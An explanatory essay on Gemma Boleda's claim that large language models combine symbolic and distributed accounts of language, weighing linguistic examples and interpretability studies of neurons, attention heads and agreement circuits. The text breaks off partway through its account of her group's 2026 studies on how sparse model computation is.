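# Gemma Boleda's view of large language models as a synthesis of symbolic and distributed approaches to language

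## What does Boleda claim, and what would it change in linguistic theory?

Gemma Boleda is a computational linguist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In her 2025 position paper, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, she argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combine two ways of describing language that researchers have treated as rivals since the mid-twentieth century.

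The symbolic approach describes language with discrete categories, such as noun and verb, and discrete rules that combine them. The distributed approach describes it with vectors, long lists of continuous numbers whose single components usually have no meaning of their own. (Boleda's preprint of February 2025, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, has "continuous" where the published version has "distributed".)

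The rivalry between symbolic and distributed approaches has different names in different fields. In cognitive science, classicists hold that the mind manipulates symbols, while connectionists hold that it works through networks of simple units. In artificial intelligence, hand-written rules compete with systems that learn from data. In linguistics, generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky in describing a language as a formal system that generates its sentences, disagree with functional and cognitive linguists, who explain grammar through meaning and use. Boleda places functional linguists in the distributed camp, even though they don't work with vectors, because the issues that divide them from formal linguists are closely related to this dispute. She also acknowledges that the boundary isn't sharp, since some formal linguists have added probabilities to their rules.

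In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) trace the quarrel in linguistics to an argument Chomsky made in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had presumably never occurred in English. A statistical model would therefore rule out both, yet speakers can tell at once that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky concluded that statistics could not capture grammar. Connectionists revived the statistical approach in the 1980s with small neural networks, one of which learned to form English past tenses. Critics replied that such networks could not represent rules. LLMs, which learn mainly by predicting text, now write fluent, grammatical prose.

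### Rules and vectors

Boleda's example of a symbolic description is a small phrase-structure grammar for the sentence "John gave a drink to Mary". With its abbreviations spelled out, it has these rules:

```
sentence             → noun phrase + verb phrase
noun phrase          → John | Mary | determiner + noun
verb phrase          → verb + noun phrase + prepositional phrase
prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase
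verb                 → gave
noun                 → drink
determiner           → a
preposition          → to
```

An arrow means "may consist of", a plus sign means "followed by" and a vertical bar separates alternatives. The derivation of the example starts with "sentence", which expands into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The noun phrase becomes "John". The verb phrase expands into a verb ("gave"), another noun phrase ("a drink") and a prepositional phrase ("to Mary"). With three possible noun phrases in three positions, the grammar generates exactly 27 sentences, including "a drink gave John to Mary", and any other string of words is outside the language. "John gave Mary a drink" is outside it because no rule puts two noun phrases after the verb.

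In a distributed description, the word "drink" is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, say (0.21, −1.30, 0.07, …), and no component stands for "noun". Words that occur in similar contexts lie close together, so "drink" is nearer to "beverage" than to "Tuesday", and nearness comes in degrees. Nobody separates syntax from meaning beforehand. A word's position reflects both its meaning and how it combines with other words, as the cognitive scientist Piantadosi (2024) notes in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*.

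An LLM is a neural network, a large system of equations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a non-linear function to produce a single number. An attention head moves information from some tokens to others, for instance from a character's name to a place dozens of words later where the name is needed again. A network with this design is called a transformer. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights, without any hand-written grammar, to make the token that really came next more probable.

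### Language as both regular and messy

Boleda holds that language is both regular and messy, with every degree in between. She also holds that LLMs are one kind of model that can accommodate both the regularity and the messiness, and she thinks this is among the main reasons for their success. Her evidence about the models comes from studies of their inner workings, but her claim about language has to be supported by facts about language.

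Boleda takes the length of the dispute as a sign that neither side can capture language alone. This is weak evidence, since academic disputes can continue after the reasons for them are gone. Her examples are stronger evidence, and she starts with the most rule-like parts of grammar. The ending -ed marks past tense and attaches only to verbs, so "follow" has "followed" but the preposition "before" has no "befored". A singular subject needs a singular verb, so English speakers accept "a student is crossing the street" and reject "a student are crossing the street". In "Mark combs him", "him" cannot refer to Mark. Adding "not" to "I will come to lunch" reverses the claim. None of these cases has an in-between state, and in each of them a form goes systematically with a function.

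But the regularity breaks down quickly, partly because categories have fuzzy borders. In "the frightened child", the word "frightened" may be a verb form (somebody frightened the child) or an adjective like "sad" (the child feels fright). The linguists who labelled the Penn Treebank, a large corpus of English, with parts of speech allowed more than one label for such words. They reported that sometimes they could not decide between labels even with explicit criteria.

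Form and function don't always match either. Some mismatches are historical, as in "went" and "sang", which mark the past without -ed, but more come from meaning. In "A group of students from New Zealand is/are crossing the street", the subject's head noun, "group", is singular, yet speakers allow both verbs because a group consists of several people. Negation also reverses meaning less neatly than it first seemed to, since "not unhappy" does not mean "happy".

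Word meaning is the messiest area. "Fast" and "swift" differ subtly, and no firm rule determines when to use which. Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that no set of conditions picks out all games and nothing else; they share at most a family resemblance. Yet Boleda finds crisp distinctions even here. The animal and computer-device senses of "mouse" are clearly separate, the concept "five" is sharper than the concept "fast", and reference, the relation between an expression and the particular thing it picks out, is in her view largely discrete. She therefore places language on a continuum, with morphosyntax (word forms and sentence structure) towards the discrete end and word meaning towards the fuzzy end, with exceptions in both.

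### Why one more feature does not help

The "group" sentence also shows why Boleda doubts that linguists can patch a symbolic grammar. If a rule makes the verb copy the number of the subject's head noun, it yields only "is", because "group" is singular. A linguist can fix this by adding a feature, DENOTES-PLURALITY, to the dictionary entry for "group" and loosening the rule so that nouns with this feature may also take a plural verb. Boleda acknowledges that formal linguists have developed highly sophisticated accounts of agreement along these lines.

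A forest consists of many trees, yet "the forest are burning" sounds wrong to most speakers, so the feature cannot simply mean that a noun stands for a collection. Working out what else it means requires looking at how speakers think about groups of people and groups of trees. Meaning also affects grammar in many places besides agreement. "Sneeze" does not normally take an object that ends up somewhere else, but "They sneezed the foam off the cappuccino" is fine. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, add that "she told them something" is good English and "she proclaimed them something" is odd, because this pattern tends to take simple verbs rather than Latinate ones. Each such case needs its own features. Many of them would have to come from conceptual meaning, the descriptive content of words, where discrete features perform worst; no list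 of them, for example, separates "fast" from "swift".

Boleda argues from track record, pointing to the monumental effort that went into WordNet, a large database of word senses, and into programs that pick the right sense of a word in context. She observes that computational linguists could not model word meaning at scale until distributed methods came along. This history suggests that a fully symbolic account of word meaning is unlikely to succeed, though it does not prove it impossible. Boleda herself calls the discrete encoding of conceptual meaning "arguably unfeasible".

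### What she asks of linguistic theory

Linguists have dealt with meaning's influence on grammar in two ways, and Boleda sees drawbacks in both. Formal linguists separate the semantic features that matter to grammar from what they regard as mere world knowledge, which they leave to other disciplines. Their theories are precise but exclude many language phenomena. Cognitive linguists deny that anyone can draw this line, and they try to account for the full range of phenomena. Because the relevant factors are so hard to encode, they risk describing language without being able to predict it. Boleda asks for models that handle both regularity and messiness from the start.

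If linguists accepted this demand, they would argue less about whether the plural verb after "group" belongs to grammar or to world knowledge, and they would measure how discrete each phenomenon is. Boleda calls symbolic descriptions very useful in many domains and does not want to discard them, but she rejects the idea that researchers should aim to reduce LLMs to them. As far as she can tell, methods that embrace the full range from symbolic to distributed do not exist yet, and the only roadmap she offers is that "we need to find new roads". So far she has proposed a requirement for theories, and her argument does not predict which collective nouns will take a plural verb.

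### The positions she calls sterile

Boleda argues against what she calls maximalist positions, which hold that LLMs have either settled the old dispute or have no bearing on it. She finds these positions "sterile" and gives three examples.

One is Piantadosi's paper, which first circulated in 2023. Piantadosi argues that engineers built into LLMs none of the principles that generative linguists had declared necessary, and that the models learned grammar anyway. He also regards a trained model as a genuine theory of language. To explain how that can be, he imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with distance squared. The physicist writes a single equation that covers both possibilities:

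F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

She then looks for the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 1 supports the first law and a value near 0 the second, so by fitting α she compares the two theories. Training an LLM amounts to the same procedure with billions of parameters and a huge space of possible theories, but researchers must then do much more work to learn what the fitted numbers mean.

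Piantadosi's view of discreteness is very close to Boleda's synthesis, closer than her label suggests. He describes discreteness as a special case of continuous modelling. A continuous system can settle on an all-or-nothing pattern where the data support one, as when α is near 0, and stay graded elsewhere. But Piantadosi counts this result as a defeat for the generative school, while Boleda counts it as a reason to keep both traditions.

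Her second example is the late Felix Hill, who found the ideas of cognitive linguistics in the design of the transformer. In *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, Hill (2024) compares the vector that a model first assigns to a word with what the psychologist Eleanor Rosch called a prototype, the typical case around which a category forms (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). The attention layers then adjust this typical meaning to fit the surrounding words. Hill calls his evidence circumstantial and says that transformers are not "obviously perfect" models. He is less guarded in saying that Rosch, Lakoff, Goldberg and others were right and that many influential people were wrong.

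Jon Rawski and Joshua Baumont took the opposite extreme in their 2023 reply to Piantadosi, *Modern Language Models Refute Nothing*. Futrell and Mahowald explain this line of argument by comparing neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers once used to predict the paths of the planets. Epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit reveals nothing about how planets move. If neural networks can likewise approximate any pattern, their success with language is uninformative. Chomsky, in remarks that Piantadosi quotes, similarly compared such models to a physical theory that consists of the words "Anything goes". Piantadosi replies that a simple three-layer network can also approximate any computable function, yet it predicts text poorly. The success of some designs over others is therefore a finding that needs explaining.

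Boleda sides with researchers who ask what LLMs can contribute to linguistic theory, among them Futrell and Mahowald, whose 2025 preprint she cites. They reject both the claim that LLMs don't really learn language and the claim that LLMs make linguistic theory unnecessary. They report an experiment in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text where subject and verb were always adjacent, so the text didn't show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The networks still made the verb agree with its subject, as people do, in sentences like "the key to the cabinets is on the table". Futrell and Mahowald conclude that such models learn real grammatical structure, and that linguists need their theories to describe it.

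They think of grammatical categories as "real patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A real pattern is a description that compresses and predicts behaviour even if it matches no single underlying mechanism. For example, we can predict that a woman who wants coffee will walk to a café, even if we know nothing about her atoms. "Grammatical subject" could be real in this sense even if the inside of the network is untidy. Boleda's thesis about LLMs is stronger, because it requires some parts of the network to be nearly discrete themselves.

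### Objections from both sides

Generative linguists can answer that every science idealises, and that a theory of grammar may leave out whatever is not grammar. Goodale and Mascarenhas offer a version of this defence, arguing that formal semantics does well to ignore the meanings of content words because this frees it to study how meanings combine. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald respond that Mendel's ratios still hold, but it would be odd to exclude DNA from the study of inheritance.

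Boleda's agreement example is a stronger challenge to the idealisation. A grammarian loses little by ignoring the meaning of "lion", but subject-verb agreement is a textbook rule of grammar, and after "group" it depends on what the noun means. The example makes the idealisation harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because its defenders can still say that a few well-chosen semantic features are enough for agreement.

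Another reply from generative linguists is that a model can fit data without explaining it. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, stress that children learn their language from several orders of magnitude less data than LLMs need, and they call this the central mystery of the subject. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, argue that formal theory still better explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning. These objections concern how much linguists can learn from LLMs. They do not affect Boleda's thesis about language, since "group" and "frightened" would behave the same way if LLMs did not exist. Futrell and Mahowald concede the gap in data but see no evidence that built-in grammatical structure would close it, because researchers who built such structure into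 networks made learning only somewhat more efficient. Generative linguists are not unanimous either. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, partly supports Piantadosi's critique.

Weissweiler and colleagues dispute the part of Boleda's view that treats language as regular. They argue that natural languages do not rest on rules at all. Instead, speakers know a vast network of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a range of functions, often with open slots. For example, the construction "X is the new Y" allows "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" but hardly "Orange is the new oil", so X and Y are not variables that any noun can fill. Even an adjective and a noun do not combine by a simple rule, since green tea is more yellow than green and a green card is a residence permit. Many of their colleagues disagree. In a survey they cite,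 39% of 79 language-technology researchers thought that explicit discrete rules were required.

They do allow rule-like constructions as a limiting case, which brings them closer to Boleda than their title suggests. The remaining disagreement looks testable. They say a rule applies regardless of a word's frequency or its similarity to other words, whereas a construction is affected by both. One test would be to compare agreement for rare and common nouns, which Boleda does not do. If agreement is equally reliable for both, it behaves like a rule. If it is less reliable for rare nouns, it looks more like a construction, although a generative linguist might attribute the errors to memory or attention.

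Boleda replies to both camps that "no scholar questions any of the empirical data" she has discussed, and that linguists differ in how they weigh it. Some focus on the regularities and treat the rest as special cases. Others find the special cases so common that they see the regularities as a by-product. Boleda respects both positions as deliberate theoretical choices, but maintains that regularity and messiness are equally fundamental.

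This seems fair for her own examples, but it is too generous for linguistic data more widely. Weissweiler and colleagues cite work by Tom Juzek, who collected human ratings of sentences from a standard test set. The test set, drawn from linguistics textbooks, labels each sentence either acceptable or unacceptable, but the ratings were graded. So it is still partly in dispute how sharp the regular side of language is. Boleda also notes that her data cannot show whether a category such as "verb" exists in the mind or is only a useful tool for linguists. Evidence from inside LLMs cannot settle that question either, but it can show whether a system that learned language from text has developed anything like such categories.

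## What evidence did she give that LLMs handle grammar almost symbolically?

Boleda's second thesis is that LLMs support both distributed and near-symbolic processing, and that they learn from text to use both. She says little about distributed processing because, as far as she knows, nobody disputes that neural networks can handle fuzzy matters such as word meaning. But critics have long doubted that a system built from continuous numbers can follow anything like a rule.

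### How a continuous network can act discretely

Boleda's answer starts from the non-linear functions that neurons apply to their inputs. Her example is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Near zero, the output responds strongly to the input: moving the input from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output by about 0.24, from 0.378 to 0.622. Far from zero the function is almost flat, and an equal step from 6 to 7 raises the output by less than 0.002. A neuron whose inputs usually add up to a large positive or negative number therefore works much like a switch, while a neuron whose total input stays near zero passes on fine differences. The network's learned weights determine which of these happens.

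Attention has the same flexibility. For each word, an attention head computes a score for every word it can draw on and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all words)

The head then mixes the words' vectors in these proportions. If three words have scores of 8, 0 and 0, the first gets 99.9% of the weight, so the head in effect selects that word. If the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, the first word gets only 38%, and the head returns a blend of all three.

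The formulas show that near-discrete behaviour is possible. Boleda acknowledges that they don't establish what trained networks do in practice, so she turns to interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of models.

### Her definition of near-symbolic

Boleda counts processing as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is "causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct". The part may be a neuron, an attention head or a circuit (a subgraph whose components together carry out an identifiable task), and other parts may also be involved. To show causal involvement, researchers must change the part and see whether the output changes; finding that a neuron is active whenever a past-tense verb appears is not enough.

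She admits that this definition is itself, "ironically, fuzzy". It doesn't specify how small the part must be or what counts as a single construct. She offers many examples instead of a sharper criterion, so her case depends on how good those examples are.

### Single neurons

Her favourite example comes from *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, in which Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained networks to translate United Nations documents from English. They looked for neurons whose activity predicted a grammatical property of the translation, then set such a neuron to a new value for one word of the source text. Their English-Spanish network normally translated "the interested parties" as "las partes interesadas", which is feminine. With one neuron changed, it produced the masculine "los partidos interesados". (Boleda gives this spelling; the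 original table has "interados", which is not a Spanish word.) The article, noun and adjective all changed gender together, and the meaning changed too, since "partidos" here are political parties.

Bau and colleagues call their examples cherry-picked, and their success rates are lower than this one suggests. Changing the best tense neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, the property in Boleda's example, even when they changed five neurons at once. They suspect, as Boleda also reports, that the network represents gender and number in a more distributed way than tense. The neuron also does not seem to carry out agreement. In a similar example with a number neuron, Bau and colleagues attribute the matching article and adjective to the decoder, the part of the network that produces the Spanish text.

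Researchers have since found grammatical neurons in transformers. Boleda cites Nadir Durrani and colleagues, who found one neuron that responds to verbs in the simple past and another that responds to the present continuous. She also cites Mor Geva and colleagues, who found a neuron in GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, that makes words such as "which" and "who" more probable.

Some of these neurons also appear in separately trained copies of a model, which suggests they are not accidents of a single training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons, depending on the size of the model, responded to the same inputs across the copies, but these included neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms.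 Boleda infers that language data put strong pressure on networks to develop grammatical neurons.

The data support a weaker conclusion. The most common type of shared neuron responded to a particular word or part of a word, and others responded to a letter or to a position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage of shared neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. The shared neurons still seem to matter. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), switching them off alters the model's predictions, while switching off all the others changes little.

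### Attention heads

BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, has 144 attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared the word each head weighted most heavily with grammatical relations that linguists had marked in newspaper text. One head specialised in possessives. In "many employees are working at its giant Renton, Wash., plant", it linked "its" to "plant" across five intervening tokens. This head found the right word in 80.5% of cases, compared with 47.7% for always choosing the next word. Another head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a similarly simple baseline.

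No single attention head did well on syntax as a whole. The best one reached 34.5% across all relations, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Some heads spread their attention so broadly that no word received more than about a tenth of it. Boleda takes this as a sign that the model also needs distributed processing.

The possessive head does not yet meet her definition, because Clark and colleagues observed attention without intervening on it. Attention can be strong and still have little effect on the output. In the middle layers of BERT, for example, more than half of the attention went to a marker that separates passages of text, but their estimates suggest that changing this attention would hardly have altered the output.

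### A circuit for indirect objects

Boleda's most detailed example does rest on interventions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, continues openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in over 99% of such sentences. To find out how, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced the output of one head at a time with what it produces for a sentence with three unrelated names, and checked whether Mary's lead over John shrank. They identified 26 heads, which carry out three main steps:

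1. **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it stood before.
2. **Inhibition heads** act at the final "to". They collect this record from the second "John" and pass on a signal that turns attention away from John.
3. **Name-mover heads** also act at the final "to". They attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. Since the signal suppresses "John", they copy "Mary".

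Wang and colleagues then switched off all the name-mover heads and found, to their surprise, that Mary's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named back-up heads, had taken over the copying.

When they kept only the circuit and replaced every other head's output with an average, Mary's lead was still 87% of its normal size. Their description is incomplete, though, because a targeted search turned up sets of heads whose removal badly impaired the circuit but not the full model. They also left the neuron layers unexplained, even though the model cannot do the task when all but the first are switched off.

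This circuit also probably has little to do with grammar. None of its three steps involves a verb or an object. It finds the name that occurs only once, which in these sentences is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues exploited this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from less than 1%. An extra mention of John caused no such problem. A rule about indirect objects would not depend on how often Mary had been mentioned.

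Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and tested whether the model also uses it in a second task. There, the model reads that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same as in the task with names. Boleda concludes that the circuit captures linguistic knowledge at a high level of abstraction. Merullo and colleagues describe the shared part as a general procedure for choosing among options in the text and copying one of them, which is abstract but not specifically linguistic.

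The reuse was also only partial. On the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hurt performance, and the model answered correctly only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They also point out that a circuit other researchers had found in GPT-2 small for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not presume either that reuse will occur in a new setting or that it will fail.

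### Subject-verb agreement

The best evidence for Boleda's thesis comes from subject-verb agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, examined Gemma 2B, a small multilingual model from Google. They used sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, so the model has to choose between "has" and "have" several words after a noun such as "executive". One attention head in layer 13 was decisive. It adds a vector to the model's running representation of the text, and this vector points one way for singular subjects and the opposite way for plural ones. A few neurons in later layers respond to the vector. The most influential neuron promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

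Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the same head is active in Spanish. They then added the direction that separates singular from plural in English while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the predicted verb became plural. Subtracting the direction from sentences with plural subjects made the verb singular, and the model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. They found similar heads in two other Gemma models.

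This result fits the synthesis view well. The model encodes the subject's grammatical number as a direction in a vector space, so the information is spread over many components, as in any distributed representation. Yet the direction behaves like a symbolic feature with two values, singular and plural, and it works in two languages.

Two studies from 2026 extend this work. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) searched for agreement heads in 29 languages and in models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads. The heads used for languages without such endings, such as Chinese, were much less similar to these. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. The overlap between heads thus followed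 the grammar of the languages. However, the prompts resembled a textbook exercise, with the verb and the pronoun given, so the models never had to find the subject of a natural sentence.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) complicates the idea of a dedicated circuit, because the agreement circuit researchers find in a model depends partly on which sentences they use. The paper reports 75 agreement circuits, extracted from five models using different samples of sentences. On average, the circuits kept about 90–94% of the full model's accuracy, but circuits from different samples had different connections.

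The same experiment also compared common with rare nouns, which bears on the dispute between rules and constructions. If agreement were a construction in Weissweiler and colleagues' sense, word frequency should matter. But circuits for common and rare nouns overlapped about as much as two circuits for equally common nouns. This supports the view that agreement is rule-like, at least in the circuits' connections.

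### Are these representations distributed after all?

Boleda raises two properties of neural networks that seem to count against her view. One is redundancy, where several units do the same job, as the back-up heads do. The other is polysemanticity, where one unit responds to several unrelated properties. For example, a neuron that responds to past tense will often respond to something else as well. Polysemanticity lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. In 2024, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected every attention head in GPT-2 small and found that about 90% were polysemantic.

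Boleda accepts that a representation is distributed by definition if each feature involves many units and each unit serves many features. But she argues that networks don't do everything this way, although they could. About 10% of the heads in GPT-2 small have a single function, even though polysemanticity would be more efficient. Most of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found across models are also monosemantic.

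The reply rebuts the claim that LLMs are entirely distributed, but it does less to show that they handle grammar almost symbolically. Ten percent of 144 heads is about 14, and a head with a single function need not have a grammatical one. The heads in her main example are not specific to one construct either, since many that help to find "Mary" also help to find "blue". Boleda could say that their single function is copying, but copying is not a linguistic construct. Her evidence of reuse therefore fits poorly with her definition, because the more widely the model uses a component, the less specific that component is to any one part of grammar.

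The evidence is also selective, because researchers tend to study tasks with a clear right answer and report the components they can interpret. Boleda calls for methods that go beyond "specific, cherry-picked phenomena", and her group's later experiments address this gap.

### Does a dedicated unit amount to a symbol?

One of the paper's reviewers objected that nobody had yet shown that these local mechanisms "truly function as symbolic components in a larger sense", or that they scale up to general rules and logical inference. Boleda replies that this is outside the scope of her article, but she points to some evidence. Besides the work of Merullo and colleagues, she cites a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found components for addition that the model uses in very different contexts, including some where nobody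 has explicitly asked for a sum. Boleda calls these findings preliminary, and they concern arithmetic, where one would expect rule-like processing anyway.

The objection has a long history. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Boleda does not cite, argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that symbols must combine into structures. A complex symbol contains simpler ones as parts, and how the system processes it depends on how the parts are arranged. This would explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A network with one unit for each of these sentences would not qualify as symbolic, however reliable the units were, because neither unit has "John" as a part.

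By this standard, a tense neuron is only a label. The circuit for names comes closer to meeting the standard. Its inhibition heads rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself, so the same steps work for any pair of names, much like a rule with variables. But the circuit does not combine the names into a larger structure. In the Gemma experiments, the head passes on the subject's grammatical number, but the analysis does not show how the model identifies the subject, which is the step that depends on sentence structure.

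A distributed network could in principle meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard. Paul Smolensky, whom Boleda cites on the symbolic potential of neural networks, showed how to combine a word's vector with a vector for its role in the sentence, so that "John" as lover and "John" as beloved are represented differently. Boleda's examples do not show that LLMs do this. She uses "symbolic" as an umbrella term that also covers "discrete" and "localist" (one unit for one property), and most of her evidence concerns those two properties. There is much less support in it for the claim that LLMs combine symbols by rule.

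### Symbolic but not interpretable

The metareviewer, who summed up the reviews, said that symbols appeal to researchers because people can understand them. Boleda should therefore show either that the near-discrete representations in LLMs are interpretable in the same way, or that the notion of a symbol makes sense without interpretability. She chose the second option. Her preprint required near-symbolic units to process information "in an interpretable fashion", but the published definition drops this condition.

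In Boleda's view, language is only partly symbolic, so a model that captures all of it cannot be a complete symbolic system, and no translation into symbols will make it fully transparent. Researchers can still extract rules for particular phenomena, such as the choice between "has" and "have", but these rules would leave out whatever the model does in a distributed way, such as choosing "swift" over "fast".

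Boleda no longer includes interpretability in her definition of near-symbolic, but it is still her main way of recognising what is near-symbolic. When she defends the synthesis view against the objection that everything in LLMs is distributed, she points out that researchers have reverse-engineered "specific interpretable algorithms" from them. This evidence would not cover any near-symbolic units that nobody can interpret.

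## Have her group's later experiments supported the claim?

In a seminar talk on 22 January 2026, two months after her paper came out, Boleda called the synthesis view a "nice story" and asked whether it holds up. She was concerned about cherry-picking, which her paper had already criticised. Researchers take a textbook notion, such as agreement, and check whether and how a model encodes it. They can miss discrete mechanisms that don't match any textbook notion. They also can't tell how common near-symbolic processing is, because finding ten grammatical neurons doesn't show what the rest of the network does.

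She also makes the testable prediction that a model should encode grammar more symbolically and conceptual meaning in a more distributed way, because different parts of language put different pressures on it during training.

### A discrete mechanism that favours frequent words

Her group had already found one mechanism that textbooks would not have suggested, by investigating extreme values inside language models. After a model processes a text, it computes its prediction from a vector of several thousand dimensions in its last layer. A few of these dimensions take extreme values for most texts. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and ranked all the values in the last layer by size, ignoring sign. They called a dimension an outlier if its median value across the passages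 fell within the top 1% of this ranking.

The researchers found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120. To see what these dimensions do, they set them to zero and let the model predict the next word. They also did the reverse, keeping the outliers and setting all other dimensions to zero. The last column of the table gives the words and punctuation marks that each model then predicted more than 1,000 times.

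| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Favoured by the outliers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | the, a, D |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | the, a, un, two, large |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | in, comma, opening bracket, and |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | the, comma, The, in, A |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | the, comma |
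| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | I |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | none |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | none |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time. Predicting "the" is a sensible default for a model with no other information, because "the" and "a" together are the correct answer in 7.5% of cases.

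A model scores each word by multiplying the last-layer vector, component by component, with the word's own vector and adding up the products, so Macocco and colleagues could separate the outliers' share of a score from the rest. For the words that pythia-12b favours by default, the 36 outliers contribute about as much as the other 5,084 dimensions together. When a rarer word fits the context better, the other dimensions can jointly outweigh the outliers.

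Boleda counts this as a near-symbolic mechanism because a very small part of the network has a clear function and a causal effect. But that function is to promote frequent words, which her hypothesis doesn't predict. The lists in the table include commas, "two" and "large" and don't follow grammatical categories, which weakens the possible defence that the most frequent English words are mostly grammatical ones, such as articles and prepositions. The comparison with symbols is also loose. A feature for singular and plural has to change with the subject, while an outlier dimension is extreme for most inputs, so it acts more like a standing bias.

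Not all models have this mechanism, either. In opt-13b and gemma-9b the outliers hardly affect accuracy. In stable-12b they matter a lot, but removing them makes the model's predictions less varied, whereas removing them from the other models makes predictions more varied.

### How much of the network does a prediction need?

Outlier dimensions show that a discrete mechanism exists, but they don't show how much of a model's processing is discrete. To approach that question, Boleda's group measured how much of a network is needed to reproduce a prediction. If most predictions depended on small circuits, a small part of the network should be enough.

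The group treats a model as a graph. Each node is the vector for one token at one stage of processing, and each edge is an operation that contributes to such a vector. An edge may be an attention head bringing information from one particular token to another, a layer of neurons acting on one token, or a residual connection, which passes a vector on unchanged. The researchers keep some of the edges, which they call the trace, and set all the others to zero. They then compare the trace's prediction with that of the full model:

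error = ½ · (sum over all words of |probability in full model − probability from trace|)

If the full model gives "Mary" 70% and "John" 30%, and the trace gives each 50%, the error is 0.2. An error of 0 means the predictions are identical.

The group published two studies with this method in 2026, and they reached opposite conclusions. In January, *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, with no point at which a small trace suddenly became good enough. In OLMo2-7B, a trace with 30% of the edges recovered the most likely next word but at most the top 20% of the probability. The paper concluded that LLM processing is generally dense and presented this as a challenge to symbolic interpretations of LLMs.

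In May 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues published *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They tested 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on passages of about 40 words and found "pervasive sparsity". About 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely word, and about 1% recovered the top 40–60% of the probability. Getting beyond 60% took roughly another tenfold increase in edges.

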